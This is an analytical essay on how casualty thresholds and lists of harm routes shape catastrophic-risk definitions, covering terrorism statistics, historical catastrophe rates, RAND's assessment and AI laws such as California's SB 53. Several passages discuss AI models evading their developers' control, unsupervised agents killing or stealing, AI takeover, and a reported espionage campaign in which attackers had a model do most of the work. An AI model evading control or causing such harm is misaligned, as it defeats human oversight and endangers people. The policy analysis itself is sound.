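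The severity of attacks also varies by location. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) sets different thresholds for an extreme attack in different regions, and finds that sparse data make this kind of analysis difficult for the United States and the United Kingdom. In Clauset and colleagues' data, only 11% of attacks with casualties took place in industrialised countries, but the exponent there was 2.02, against 2.51 elsewhere. Attacks with ten times the casualties were about ten times rarer in industrialised countries and 32 times rarer elsewhere. Clauset and colleagues suspect that politics as well as technology contributes to the difference, because eight countries accounted for 84% of the attacks in the industrialised group.

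### Differences between weapons

Both studies also divided attacks by weapon. In the table below, casualties include both deaths and injuries, which Clauset and colleagues counted up to June 2006. The last column gives Clauset and Woodard's estimate of the chance that each type of weapon would kill at least 2,749 people in a single attack between 1968 and 2007.

| Weapon | Attacks | Average casualties | Largest | Exponent | Chance of 2,749 deaths |
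|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 18.9 | 5,213 | 2.52 | 37% |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4.1 | 1,058 | 2.37 | 12% |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 9.3 | 5,010 | 2.17 | 6% |
| Knives | 254 | 2.4 | 107 | 2.6 | 1% |
| Fire | 133 | 16.8 | 1,200 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274.1 | 5,012 | 1.5 | 2% |

Explosives and firearms account for almost nine tenths of the attacks. Fire is much rarer, with only 133 entries, but its casualty distribution has a heavier tail. Attacks with ten times as many casualties are about 33 times rarer among explosive attacks but only about eight times rarer among fires, so fire comes second in the last column.

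Vehicles have no row of their own, so the Nice attack ten years later would have gone under "other", as the 11 September attacks did.

Clauset and Woodard's overall estimate of the chance of an attack on the scale of New York's rises to 56%, with an interval from 34% to 84%, when they divide the data by weapon. If the fitted curves are right and the weapon types are independent, preventing every chemical and biological attack would have lowered that chance only from 56.4% to about 55.4%.

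The knife estimate shows how demanding that condition is. It gives almost a 1% chance of a knife attack that kills 2,749 people, although the largest in the data had 107 casualties. The curve does not account for how many attackers such an event would require or how long it would take. The estimates for firearms and fire also extend well beyond their data, and a physical limit between the largest recorded attacks and the size being estimated would reduce them. Clauset and Woodard urge strong caution about reading the figures as forecasts. The relative order of explosives and chemical weapons is probably more reliable than any single percentage, because it rests partly on the difference between thousands of explosive attacks and nineteen chemical or biological ones.

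### Chemical and biological attacks

Non-state actors have killed comparatively few people with chemical and biological weapons, although these are at the top of most short lists of routes to mass harm. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) summarises a START database of 284 ideologically motivated attacks and attempted attacks from 1990 to 2024. At least 546 people died from the agents themselves and at least 5,845 were injured. Deaths are unknown for 28 of the attacks, so the true total is likely higher. The known deaths over those 35 years are fewer than the 587 people killed in Mogadishu on one day.

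More than four fifths of the attacks used chemicals, and only 28 used a biological agent. An earlier count from the same database, up to 2020, includes a total of 19 deaths from biological agents, so no biological attack in it can have killed fifty people. The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States killed five people and made 17 others ill.

The total of 546 deaths from chemical weapons could include several attacks that each killed more than fifty people. The best-known attack, in Tokyo in March 1995, killed about a dozen. Terrorism data also omit the deadliest mass poisoning by a non-state group. More than 900 members of a religious movement died in Jonestown, Guyana, in November 1978, most of them from poison. Accounts differ on how much of this was suicide and how much was murder, but about 300 of the dead were children. A chemical agent used by a private group has therefore killed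 several hundred people at once, though in a closed community under its leader's control.

Binder's explanation for the low tolls is that violent non-state groups generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. Sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare in the data and appears only in criminal cases involving insiders. No attack or attempt since 2011 has used a biological agent other than a toxin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. The record is therefore weak evidence of what a group with real expertise could do with a contagious disease. Someone who worries that biological weapons could kill a million people can accept every figure here and still argue that lack of skill has been the main protection so far.

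At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. Binder argues that researchers have wrongly grouped insurgents with terrorists, and that large insurgent groups often have more money and a more stable base. The typical small plot may therefore be a poor guide to the most capable attackers.

### When injuries count

Clauset and colleagues recorded 478 attacks with at least 47 casualties, counting deaths and injuries together. Their fitted curves imply that nearly six times as many attacks reach fifty casualties as reach fifty deaths. The attackers in Paris in November 2015 killed more than 120 people and wounded more than 350, so that attack passes fifty on either count, but many smaller attacks reach fifty only when the wounded are included.

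The effect is greatest for chemical weapons. Clauset and colleagues' data list 5,012 casualties for the Tokyo attack and 5,213 for the August 1998 bombing in Nairobi, but the Tokyo attack killed about a dozen people and the Nairobi bombing more than 200. Clauset and colleagues also warn that the casualty figure for Tokyo is too high. That figure distorts the average for all 19 chemical and biological attacks, which is 274 casualties. The other 18 average about 11, which is below the average for explosives.

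Laws and policies that include injuries often count only serious ones, which makes the Tokyo attack a borderline case for a threshold of fifty. Thousands of people sought treatment, and medical accounts usually class about fifty of them as critically or severely ill, including some who later died. The attack is well below a threshold of fifty deaths and far above one of fifty injuries of any kind. Whether it meets a threshold of fifty deaths or serious injuries depends on how doctors graded a few patients.

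## What remains at millions of deaths

No vehicle attack, shooting or fire in the terrorism record has killed close to a million people, so a threshold in the millions removes most of the routes that a list with a threshold of fifty deaths has to include. Most events that have killed millions were famines, wars and epidemics, and armies fought some of those wars with swords and spears, so the remaining routes are not mainly exotic weapons.

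### Where the line falls

Bostrom and Ćirković set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly ten million deaths. According to Baum, damage of about $10 trillion also qualifies under their definition, so an event that killed few people could still be a global catastrophe. Covid-19 exceeds the death threshold by the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

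*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses a much higher threshold. It defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% means 1.2 billion deaths, 120 times the earlier figure. Bostrom chose this threshold to suit his question of whether some inventions would justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance or world government. He thinks even people who distrust such measures would accept them to prevent disasters well short of extinction.

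The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, sets no casualty threshold. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its definition of a threat also covers anything that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". U.S. law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States, so the cause of a purely national disaster could qualify as a threat.

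The Act gives examples of threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, collisions with asteroids or comets, and dangers from emerging technologies. These are only examples, and the last could include technologies that nobody has invented yet. Yet the U.S. Code also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress "a comprehensive list" of potential threats every ten years, including very unlikely ones. Without a casualty threshold, it is hard to see how anyone could check that the list is complete. If it omitted a famine that could kill twenty million people, Congress could not tell from the Act whether that was a mistake.

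### What has killed one person in a hundred

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for the kinds of event that have reached this scale. He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He called an event a catastrophe if it killed at least 0.1% of humanity, about eight million people today, and a "strict" catastrophe if it killed at least 1% in less than a decade.

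Steinhardt found 85 catastrophes: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. He also considered technological disasters, but their tolls were much smaller. Only 17 of the 85 were strict catastrophes, all of them famines, epidemics or wars. In his post, five of the 17 are wars and four are epidemics, but the table in his working draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, has four wars and five epidemics.

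Applying other thresholds to the 17 events in that table gives shorter lists.

| Threshold | Events that pass | Kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of humanity | 17 | 8 famines, 5 epidemics, 4 wars |
| 10 million deaths | 11 | 5 famines, 3 epidemics, 3 wars |
| 10% of humanity | 2 | 2 epidemics |
| 15% of humanity | 1 | 1 epidemic |

The Black Death, which killed an estimated 27% of humanity, is the only event that reaches Bostrom's threshold of 15%. The Plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, misses it by a tenth of a percentage point. That margin means very little, because the tolls of ancient epidemics are largely guesswork and some historians think far fewer people died. An assessor who listed only routes that had already reached the threshold would list only epidemics and would leave out nuclear war.

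The row for ten million deaths is incomplete because it draws only on events that killed 1% of humanity. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people but isn't among the 17. Recent events reach an absolute threshold more easily because the population has grown. Qin's wars of unification in the third century BC killed about two million people, which was 1% of humanity then and would be 0.025% now.

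Among fast events that killed at least 1% of humanity, Steinhardt found that frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share who died. If *f*(*r*) is the number of events a year that kill at least a share *r*, then

*f*(*r*) ≈ 0.02 × (1% / *r*).

Events that kill 10% of humanity should then happen about once in 500 years, with a 5% chance in any 25 years. Events at Bostrom's threshold should happen about once in 750 years. Each tenfold increase in the death toll makes these events only ten times rarer, compared with about 25 times rarer for terrorist attacks, so very large events matter much more here than they do for terrorism.

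The estimate at 10% is an extrapolation. The deadliest event since 1500 in Steinhardt's table is the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of humanity, and only two events in more than 2,000 years passed 10%. That rate is closer to one every thousand years than the one every 500 years that the formula predicts. The formula also fails below 1%. It predicts an event that kills 0.1% of humanity every five years, but Steinhardt counted fewer than one a decade, perhaps because records omit many smaller disasters.

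The record may also be a poor guide to the present. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second. He attributes the decline in famines to better food production and storage, and hopes the decline will last. He is less confident about the decline in wars, which he credits to American dominance.

The historical list includes political killing, but partly under other headings. Steinhardt did not list genocides separately because many took place during wars and he had already counted their victims. Forced labour has its own category, and he names bad government policy as a cause of famines. An assessor who reads only the headings could miss how many of these deaths resulted from what a state did to its own subjects.

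The headings overlap in other ways too. Most deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas came from disease, though the colonisation was also a conquest. Famine helped start the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and drought, hunger and disease then killed many of its victims. Steinhardt's data include that rebellion twice, as a war and as a famine. So an assessor who examines each route separately may find that none reaches the threshold, even though two or three together would.

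### Starting large or growing

Steinhardt sorts the causes of millions of deaths into three main groups: natural events that affect a whole region or the world, self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people who want land, resources or power. He infers that a cause must either start at global scale or have a way to reach it, such as self-replication or coordination. A volcanic eruption that darkens the sky starts at that scale, while an epidemic reaches it as the pathogen replicates, and an army reaches it by organising millions of people.

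An assessor can apply this rule, unlike a list of past disasters, to a technology that has no record. Steinhardt uses the rule to explain his concern about engineered pathogens and some kinds of nanotechnology, since both could copy themselves.

The rule excludes firearms and explosives as tools of a lone attacker, but not as the equipment of armies. An AI model that made it easier to start or prolong a large war could contribute to millions of deaths without helping anyone obtain an unusual weapon.

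Steinhardt also looked at the extinction of other species and found the same causes. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when the usual rate would have produced about 4%. He follows a review by Koch and Barnosky, who attribute most of the excess to humans, with climate change as a contributor. Most predators do not exterminate their prey, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans were an exception because they were new to many of their prey and could live on other food. Self-replication is therefore not enough to cause extinction, and Steinhardt notes that most new pathogens don't wipe out their hosts either.

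The rule comes from the same events it explains, so its fit with the record is weak evidence that it covers every future case. "Coordination" is also broad enough to include almost anything a government or a large movement might do. The three groups may well be complete, but only because each is so broad.

Bostrom describes another way millions could die, in which many people act separately. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing great harm, no global authority can solve problems that countries must solve together, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation if they could.

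His main thought experiment imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. One person with one bomb could not devastate civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. Expected deaths are then

*D* = *N* × *q* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of people able to act, *q* the share who would and *d* the deaths each causes. Suppose that 120 million people are able to act, one in 100,000 of them does, and each kills a million people. The total is 1.2 billion deaths, exactly Bostrom's threshold, although no single incident comes close to it and nobody coordinates anything.

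Greater destructiveness can therefore make up for a weapon being harder to make, and vice versa. Bostrom imagines a weapon that a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon could destroy only part of a city, but if it could spread by itself and kill billions, one successful team would be enough to cause that many deaths.

Bostrom adds three types of danger that involve no wish to destroy civilisation. Powerful states might have strong incentives to strike first, or millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gases. A technology might also have a hidden danger that nobody discovers until it is too late. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. For lists of routes to mass harm, it supports only the limited point that a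 route can pass a threshold because many people use it, as well as because each event is large.

### Six hazards in an official assessment

The research organisation RAND published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) under the 2022 Act. The government agencies that commissioned the report asked RAND to focus on six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. Five of these match examples in the Act. The sixth, AI, replaces the Act's "emerging technologies", and the report covers synthetic biology under pandemics.

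| Kind of event | Steinhardt, at least 0.1% | Steinhardt, at least 1% in under a decade | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 28 | 8 | No separate entry |
| War | 33 | 4 | Nuclear war only |
| Epidemic | 15 | 5 | Severe pandemics |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 | No entry |
| Natural disaster | 3 | 0 | Impacts and supervolcanoes |
| Climate change | No separate entry | No separate entry | Included |
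| AI | No entry | No entry | Included |

Epidemics, famine and conventional war are the three kinds of event that have quickly killed 1% of humanity, but only epidemics have a full entry on RAND's list. Famine would cause many of the deaths after a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption, but it has no entry of its own. Conventional war is also missing, although two such wars killed about 90 million people in the twentieth century.

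The commission had some reason to depart from the historical record. The Act concerns harm that would set back civilisation worldwide, and neither world war clearly did that for long. Steinhardt's data also don't cover hazards that have never happened. Willis and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, far more than any war on the historical list.

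The entries seem to qualify for different reasons, though. RAND gives a return period of about 15,000 years for a supereruption and about ten million years for an asteroid impact that devastates the world. A cut-off of once in ten thousand years would exclude both. They are on the list because they are physically possible and extremely destructive. Famine is not on the list, although it has caused eight strict catastrophes since 1315.

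RAND reports estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%, which could justify either including or excluding it under almost any frequency cut-off. Whether climate change counts as a global catastrophe depends heavily on its severity. RAND considers warming of 2°C likely and catastrophic for some regions but not globally. Warming of more than 4°C might be a global catastrophe, but RAND puts the chance of it below 1%.

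Earlier lists are longer. The contents of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) add supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares and particle accelerator accidents. The Oxford Martin School's official description of the book (2008) also names terrorism, totalitarianism, advanced nanotechnology and social collapse. Some of these are causes and others are consequences, so counting entries would not show which list covers more.

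Willis and colleagues do not present their list of six risks as complete. They call for continued work to identify other risks that "might be lurking in the shadows of society's collective ignorance".

### Why an entry for AI reopens the list

"Asteroid impact" refers to a physical event, from which scientists can work out how people would die, whereas "AI" refers to something that might cause or carry out a catastrophe, without specifying how. An AI system might help someone start an epidemic, make a nuclear war more likely, or act against people in a way nobody has thought of yet.

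Willis and colleagues describe AI mainly as an amplifier of other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In that role, AI raises the probability of routes already on the list rather than adding a new one. If an assessor recorded the increase under each of those routes, a separate entry for AI would count the same danger twice.

RAND also includes the possibility that AI destabilises society or leaves humans without power over their future. If AI is an actor in its own right, the AI entry covers every means AI could use. The list may then be complete, but only as a list ending in "anything else" would be. An assessor cannot test a model against that entry until someone specifies possible means.

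A defender of a closed list can answer that an AI system is subject to the same physical limits as people, so if only a few mechanisms can kill a million people, it has to use one of them. That reply is sound, but it makes the AI entry unnecessary, and the argument then depends entirely on the list of mechanisms. The assessor still has to show that this list is complete for an actor that may find options people have missed.

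"War" has the same problem, because it also describes what people do without limiting how they do it. The deadliest entries in the historical record were therefore open-ended long before anyone added AI to the list.

Steinhardt's rule gives a reason to expect AI to reach a large scale. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, he notes that AI systems can copy themselves, can adapt quickly to new data, and might learn to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. They could also cause political unrest by displacing workers. He estimated that AI would add ten percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years. This estimate is a personal judgement and does not follow from the historical data. He also acknowledges that earlier technologies caused no such catastrophe, and that AI research might reduce famine or the effects of climate change.

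RAND found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on either the likelihood or the consequences of an AI catastrophe. The loss of human control it describes might not kill anyone at first, so a threshold that counts only deaths could miss it.

### Dangers that scientists noticed late

One way to test whether a list is complete is to see what people have had to add to it. In the early 1980s, scientists including Paul Crutzen, Richard Turco and Carl Sagan warned that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cool the Earth. Crops might then fail in countries no bomb had hit. The United States had dropped the first atomic bombs almost forty years earlier, and Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter.

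This added a new mechanism to a heading already on everyone's list, nuclear war, and changed which casualty thresholds nuclear war could pass. Hundreds of millions of direct deaths would fall short of Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion, but billions of indirect deaths would exceed it. Whether nuclear war belongs on the list at that threshold therefore depends on its indirect effects, which RAND considers less predictable than the direct ones.

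It also changed what a government would have to prepare for. Bomb shelters do little for people who run out of food a year later in a neutral country. RAND includes food stockpiles among the measures for responding to a nuclear war.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They feared such bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. They thought the ability to create them was probably at least ten years away.

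Whether this was a new route depends on how broadly the routes are defined. Mirror bacteria fit Steinhardt's group of self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, so they add no new route to that list. They fit RAND's heading of severe pandemics less well, because a pandemic usually means a disease that passes between people, and the warning also concerned bacteria that might persist in the environment and harm crops and wild species. Plans that rely on isolating patients would not address most of that harm.

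Both cases support the claim that there are few broad kinds of catastrophe, since neither required a new kind. But they count against the stronger claim that assessors know what each kind contains or how to guard against it. Two cases cannot show how often new dangers are added to existing kinds, and nobody can count the dangers scientists have not yet noticed.

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that would burn the atmosphere. This would have added a new route to mass harm, one that started at global scale. According to Bostrom, calculations indicated that it would not happen, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed them.

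Bostrom compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists had predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that part of the bomb's fuel would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the earlier one. Castle Bravo is a real example of the flawed calculations that Ord and colleagues warn about.

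### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Most lists at this scale assume that a catastrophe is an event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions that assumption for the most extreme outcomes, human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI causes the outcome. She quotes Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a set of events that do great harm only when added together.

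Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens institutions, markets and trust until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She draws the disruptions from what researchers usually call the social risks of AI, including manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and the displacement of workers. None of these has to be catastrophic by itself, and the trigger might be modest.

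Steinhardt's historical data makes part of this plausible. Famine had weakened Europe's population before the Black Death, and hunger, disease and rebellion together brought down the Ming dynasty. These disasters are evidence that harms can compound. But societies recovered from them, so they aren't evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

In Bostrom's example of many people with powerful weapons, an assessor can multiply the number of incidents by the deaths in each, but in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulation the harms interact, so adding up the deaths from each disruption may greatly underestimate the total. The accumulation hypothesis is also hard to test, because almost any social harm could turn out to contribute and nobody knows how much strain a society can take.

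A definition or counting rule can exclude this kind of catastrophe before anyone examines it. Ord's definition excludes it deliberately. Steinhardt's strict list leaves out anything that lasted a decade or more, however many people it killed. A casualty threshold for single incidents would also exclude it, since each disruption might fall below the threshold and the trigger might kill very few people directly.

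## Thresholds and route lists in law

Several laws and bills on advanced AI contain a casualty threshold, and most of them also list the routes to harm they cover. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, became the model for most of the others. The law sets its threshold at more than fifty casualties, which a truck attack can easily cause, but its list of routes leaves out nearly all such attacks.

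### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two harms. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost or damaged. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

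- (A) provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- (C) evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 has no residual clause to extend its list to other harms of comparable severity. It excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

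The definition determines which risks large developers must write about. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. OpenAI, for example, has published a document on how it complies. SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Companies may assess other dangers, but the law doesn't require it, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover statements about those dangers.

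SB 53 uses a much lower threshold for reporting incidents. If a developer loses control of a model and one person dies or suffers bodily injury, the developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The same applies if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and the theft leads to a death or injury. This lower threshold doesn't cover misuse by ordinary customers, so a developer would not have to report that a customer had used its model's help to kill forty people, even with a chemical weapon.

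### Four incidents under the definition

Four hypothetical incidents show how the casualty threshold and the list of routes work together. In each, the model contributed materially, its help was not publicly available elsewhere, and the only casualties were the people who died.

**A person uses a model's advice in a vehicle attack that kills 80 people.** The toll passes the threshold, but the attack probably isn't catastrophic under SB 53. A vehicle is not one of the four kinds of weapon in (A), and a person carried out the attack, which rules out the natural reading of (B). A lawyer could argue that (B) still applies because the model's advice was itself unsupervised conduct, and a human who knowingly gave the same help might be guilty of murder as an accomplice. That reading seems strained, because the user asked for the advice and decided what to do with it. (C) doesn't fit well either,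 because even if the user had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the user would have evaded the developer's control, not the model.

If an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) deliberately causes the same 80 deaths with nobody supervising it, (B) applies, because its conduct would be murder if a human did it. The clause doesn't mention weapons, so killing with a vehicle, a fire or a method nobody has thought of would also count.

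That clause still has limits, because murder in California normally requires malice, which can include a conscious disregard for human life. If the agent killed 80 people through a mistake, a human who made the same mistake might be guilty only of involuntary manslaughter, which is not on the list. It is also unclear how a court would decide what state of mind a piece of software had. Only (C) avoids the problem, since it requires no crime, but it applies only if the agent evaded someone's control. An agent that makes a fatal mistake while doing the job its owner gave it might fall under neither clause.

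In the simplest case, a chemical attack carried out with expert-level help from a model kills 60 people, and it counts under (A). If the model's help had fallen short of expert level, the attack would not count under (A) even if it had killed 600.

A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in losses passes the threshold for money, but it counts only if an agent carried it out without meaningful supervision, as (B) requires. If a criminal directed the model throughout, the attack is excluded, because (A) omits cyberattacks. This is odd, since the Legislature's findings at the start of the law list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that concern it.

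SB 53 does not specify how much involvement makes human oversight "meaningful". On one reading, an attack creates a catastrophic risk if the attacker leaves everything to the model, but not if the attacker checks its work. Many real attacks would fall between those two cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had its model do 80% to 90% of the work and stepped in at a few decision points.

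For human misuse, SB 53's definition covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although people have killed more than fifty at once with vehicles, firearms, fire and explosives. For an unsupervised AI system, the definition limits the kinds of wrong that count but not the methods. SB 53 is therefore not evidence that only a few routes lead to fifty deaths, because the Legislature chose which routes to regulate and made no claim about how many exist.

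### From "mass casualties" to fifty

Earlier versions of this list were open-ended. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of how a model might do so: by making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control. The order introduced these examples with "such as", so it also covered models that could pose a serious risk in other ways.

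California's SB 1047, a bill that the Legislature passed in 2024, used much the same categories as Biden's order. Nathan Calvin, who worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, made the comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The bill covered "mass casualties" from the four kinds of weapon. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. It did not define how many casualties counted as "mass".

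SB 1047 had a residual clause for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". If sixty deaths from a chemical weapon were mass casualties, eighty deaths in a vehicle attack would seem at least as severe, so the clause might have covered the first of the four incidents. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the specific entries. This clause specified comparable severity, not a similar kind of harm, which is an argument against reading it that way. It kept the list open but left developers unsure what they had to guard against.

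Newsom vetoed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, quotes his objection that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In other words, he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, though he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

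The July 2025 draft of SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, doubled the monetary threshold to $1 billion, and dropped the residual clause. By September the casualty threshold had fallen to 50, but the list of routes to harm had become narrower.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
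| Money | $500 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cyberattack directed by a person | Included for critical infrastructure | Included | Not included |
| Crimes by a model | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Residual clause | Yes | No | No |

Small changes of wording account for some of the narrowing. The July draft applied to crimes that a model committed with "limited human intervention", while the enacted law applies only to those committed with no meaningful human intervention. The draft also counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law counts only harm from a single incident. Under the draft, ten attacks that killed twelve people each could together have passed the higher threshold if they belonged to one scheme. Under the enacted law,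 they might all fall below the lower one.

The threshold fell from 100 deaths to 50. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The list does not include the new threshold, which makes sense because a lower threshold widens the definition. Legislators may have accepted it in exchange for a shorter list of routes, but this is a guess. The committee's summary contains no estimate of how often events reach fifty deaths and no argument that something changes at that level.

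The effect of the lower threshold is easier to estimate than the motive for it. On the curve that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorist attacks, those with at least fifty deaths are about 2.6 times as frequent as those with at least a hundred. The attacks in Las Vegas, on Utøya and in Nice each killed between fifty and a hundred people, but none involved a weapon on SB 53's list, so the law would not have treated them as catastrophic even if a model had advised the attacker. For human misuse, the list excludes most of the attacks that the lower threshold might have added. The lower threshold matters more for unsupervised agents, because (B) covers killing by any method.

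New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, either through the four kinds of weapon or through crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act uses California's figure of more than 50, so it isn't independent evidence that 50 is the right threshold.

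Other states are also moving towards regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Illinois's SB 315, along with the California and New York laws, as a sign of an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. States can agree on that requirement and still disagree about how many deaths a harm must involve before a framework has to cover it.

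California's casualty threshold may also be hard to revisit. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which companies the law covers ("frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"), so that they keep up with technology and the scientific literature. The law does not require this for "catastrophic risk", so the department would not have to review whether the list of dangers was still adequate even if a new route to mass harm appeared.

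### What a billion dollars adds

The threshold of $1 billion is an alternative to the threshold of fifty people, so the definition in effect equates each person with

$1,000,000,000 / 50 = $20 million.

The July draft paired the same $1 billion with 100 people, or $10 million per person. Halving the number of people while keeping the dollar amount the same made property damage count for half as much relative to human life. U.S. government agencies usually value preventing one death at $10 million to $14 million. At those values, fifty deaths correspond to $500 million to $700 million, so SB 53 requires a somewhat larger loss when the harm is financial. The gap is even wider for a threshold that also counts people who are injured but survive.

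Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage equates one death with about $1 million, a much lower figure than California's. Financial damage therefore counts for much more, relative to deaths, under their threshold.

SB 53 does not add the two kinds of harm together. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property passes neither threshold, although most people would probably consider it worse than one that kills nobody and costs $1.1 billion. Inflation will also gradually lower the financial threshold in real terms but won't affect the casualty threshold.

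The monetary threshold brings in causes that do not have to kill anyone. Extortion and theft are on the list mainly for this reason, since an unsupervised agent could steal over a billion dollars without injuring anyone. The argument that only a few physical mechanisms can kill very many people does not apply to these cases. A mechanism of mass death has to overcome the limits of distance, time and medical care, but a fraud can reach a billion dollars through many small payments or a few very large ones.

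The list still limits which losses count. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers worldwide. Parametrix, a firm that insures against such failures, estimated that this one cost large American companies more than $5 billion. If an unsupervised AI agent released a similar update by mistake, the loss would be well above the threshold, but the agent would have committed neither a cyberattack nor any of the four crimes. An agent that deliberately burned down $2 billion worth of empty buildings would have committed arson, which isn't on the list either. These losses would count only if the agent had also evaded control.

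In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property under the bill. A large listed company can lose a billion dollars in market value within minutes, with or without a serious incident. Without this exclusion, almost any embarrassing failure at such a company might have passed the threshold.

### The same number in federal bills

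The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), uses California's casualty threshold with a slightly longer list of routes. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the legal research institute LawAI describes as the product of months of intense negotiation between the two representatives.

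The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, the single-incident requirement, and the clauses on unsupervised conduct and evading control. Its weapons clause differs from California's by adding cyber weapons to the other four kinds and replacing "expert-level" assistance with assistance that "is not publicly available".

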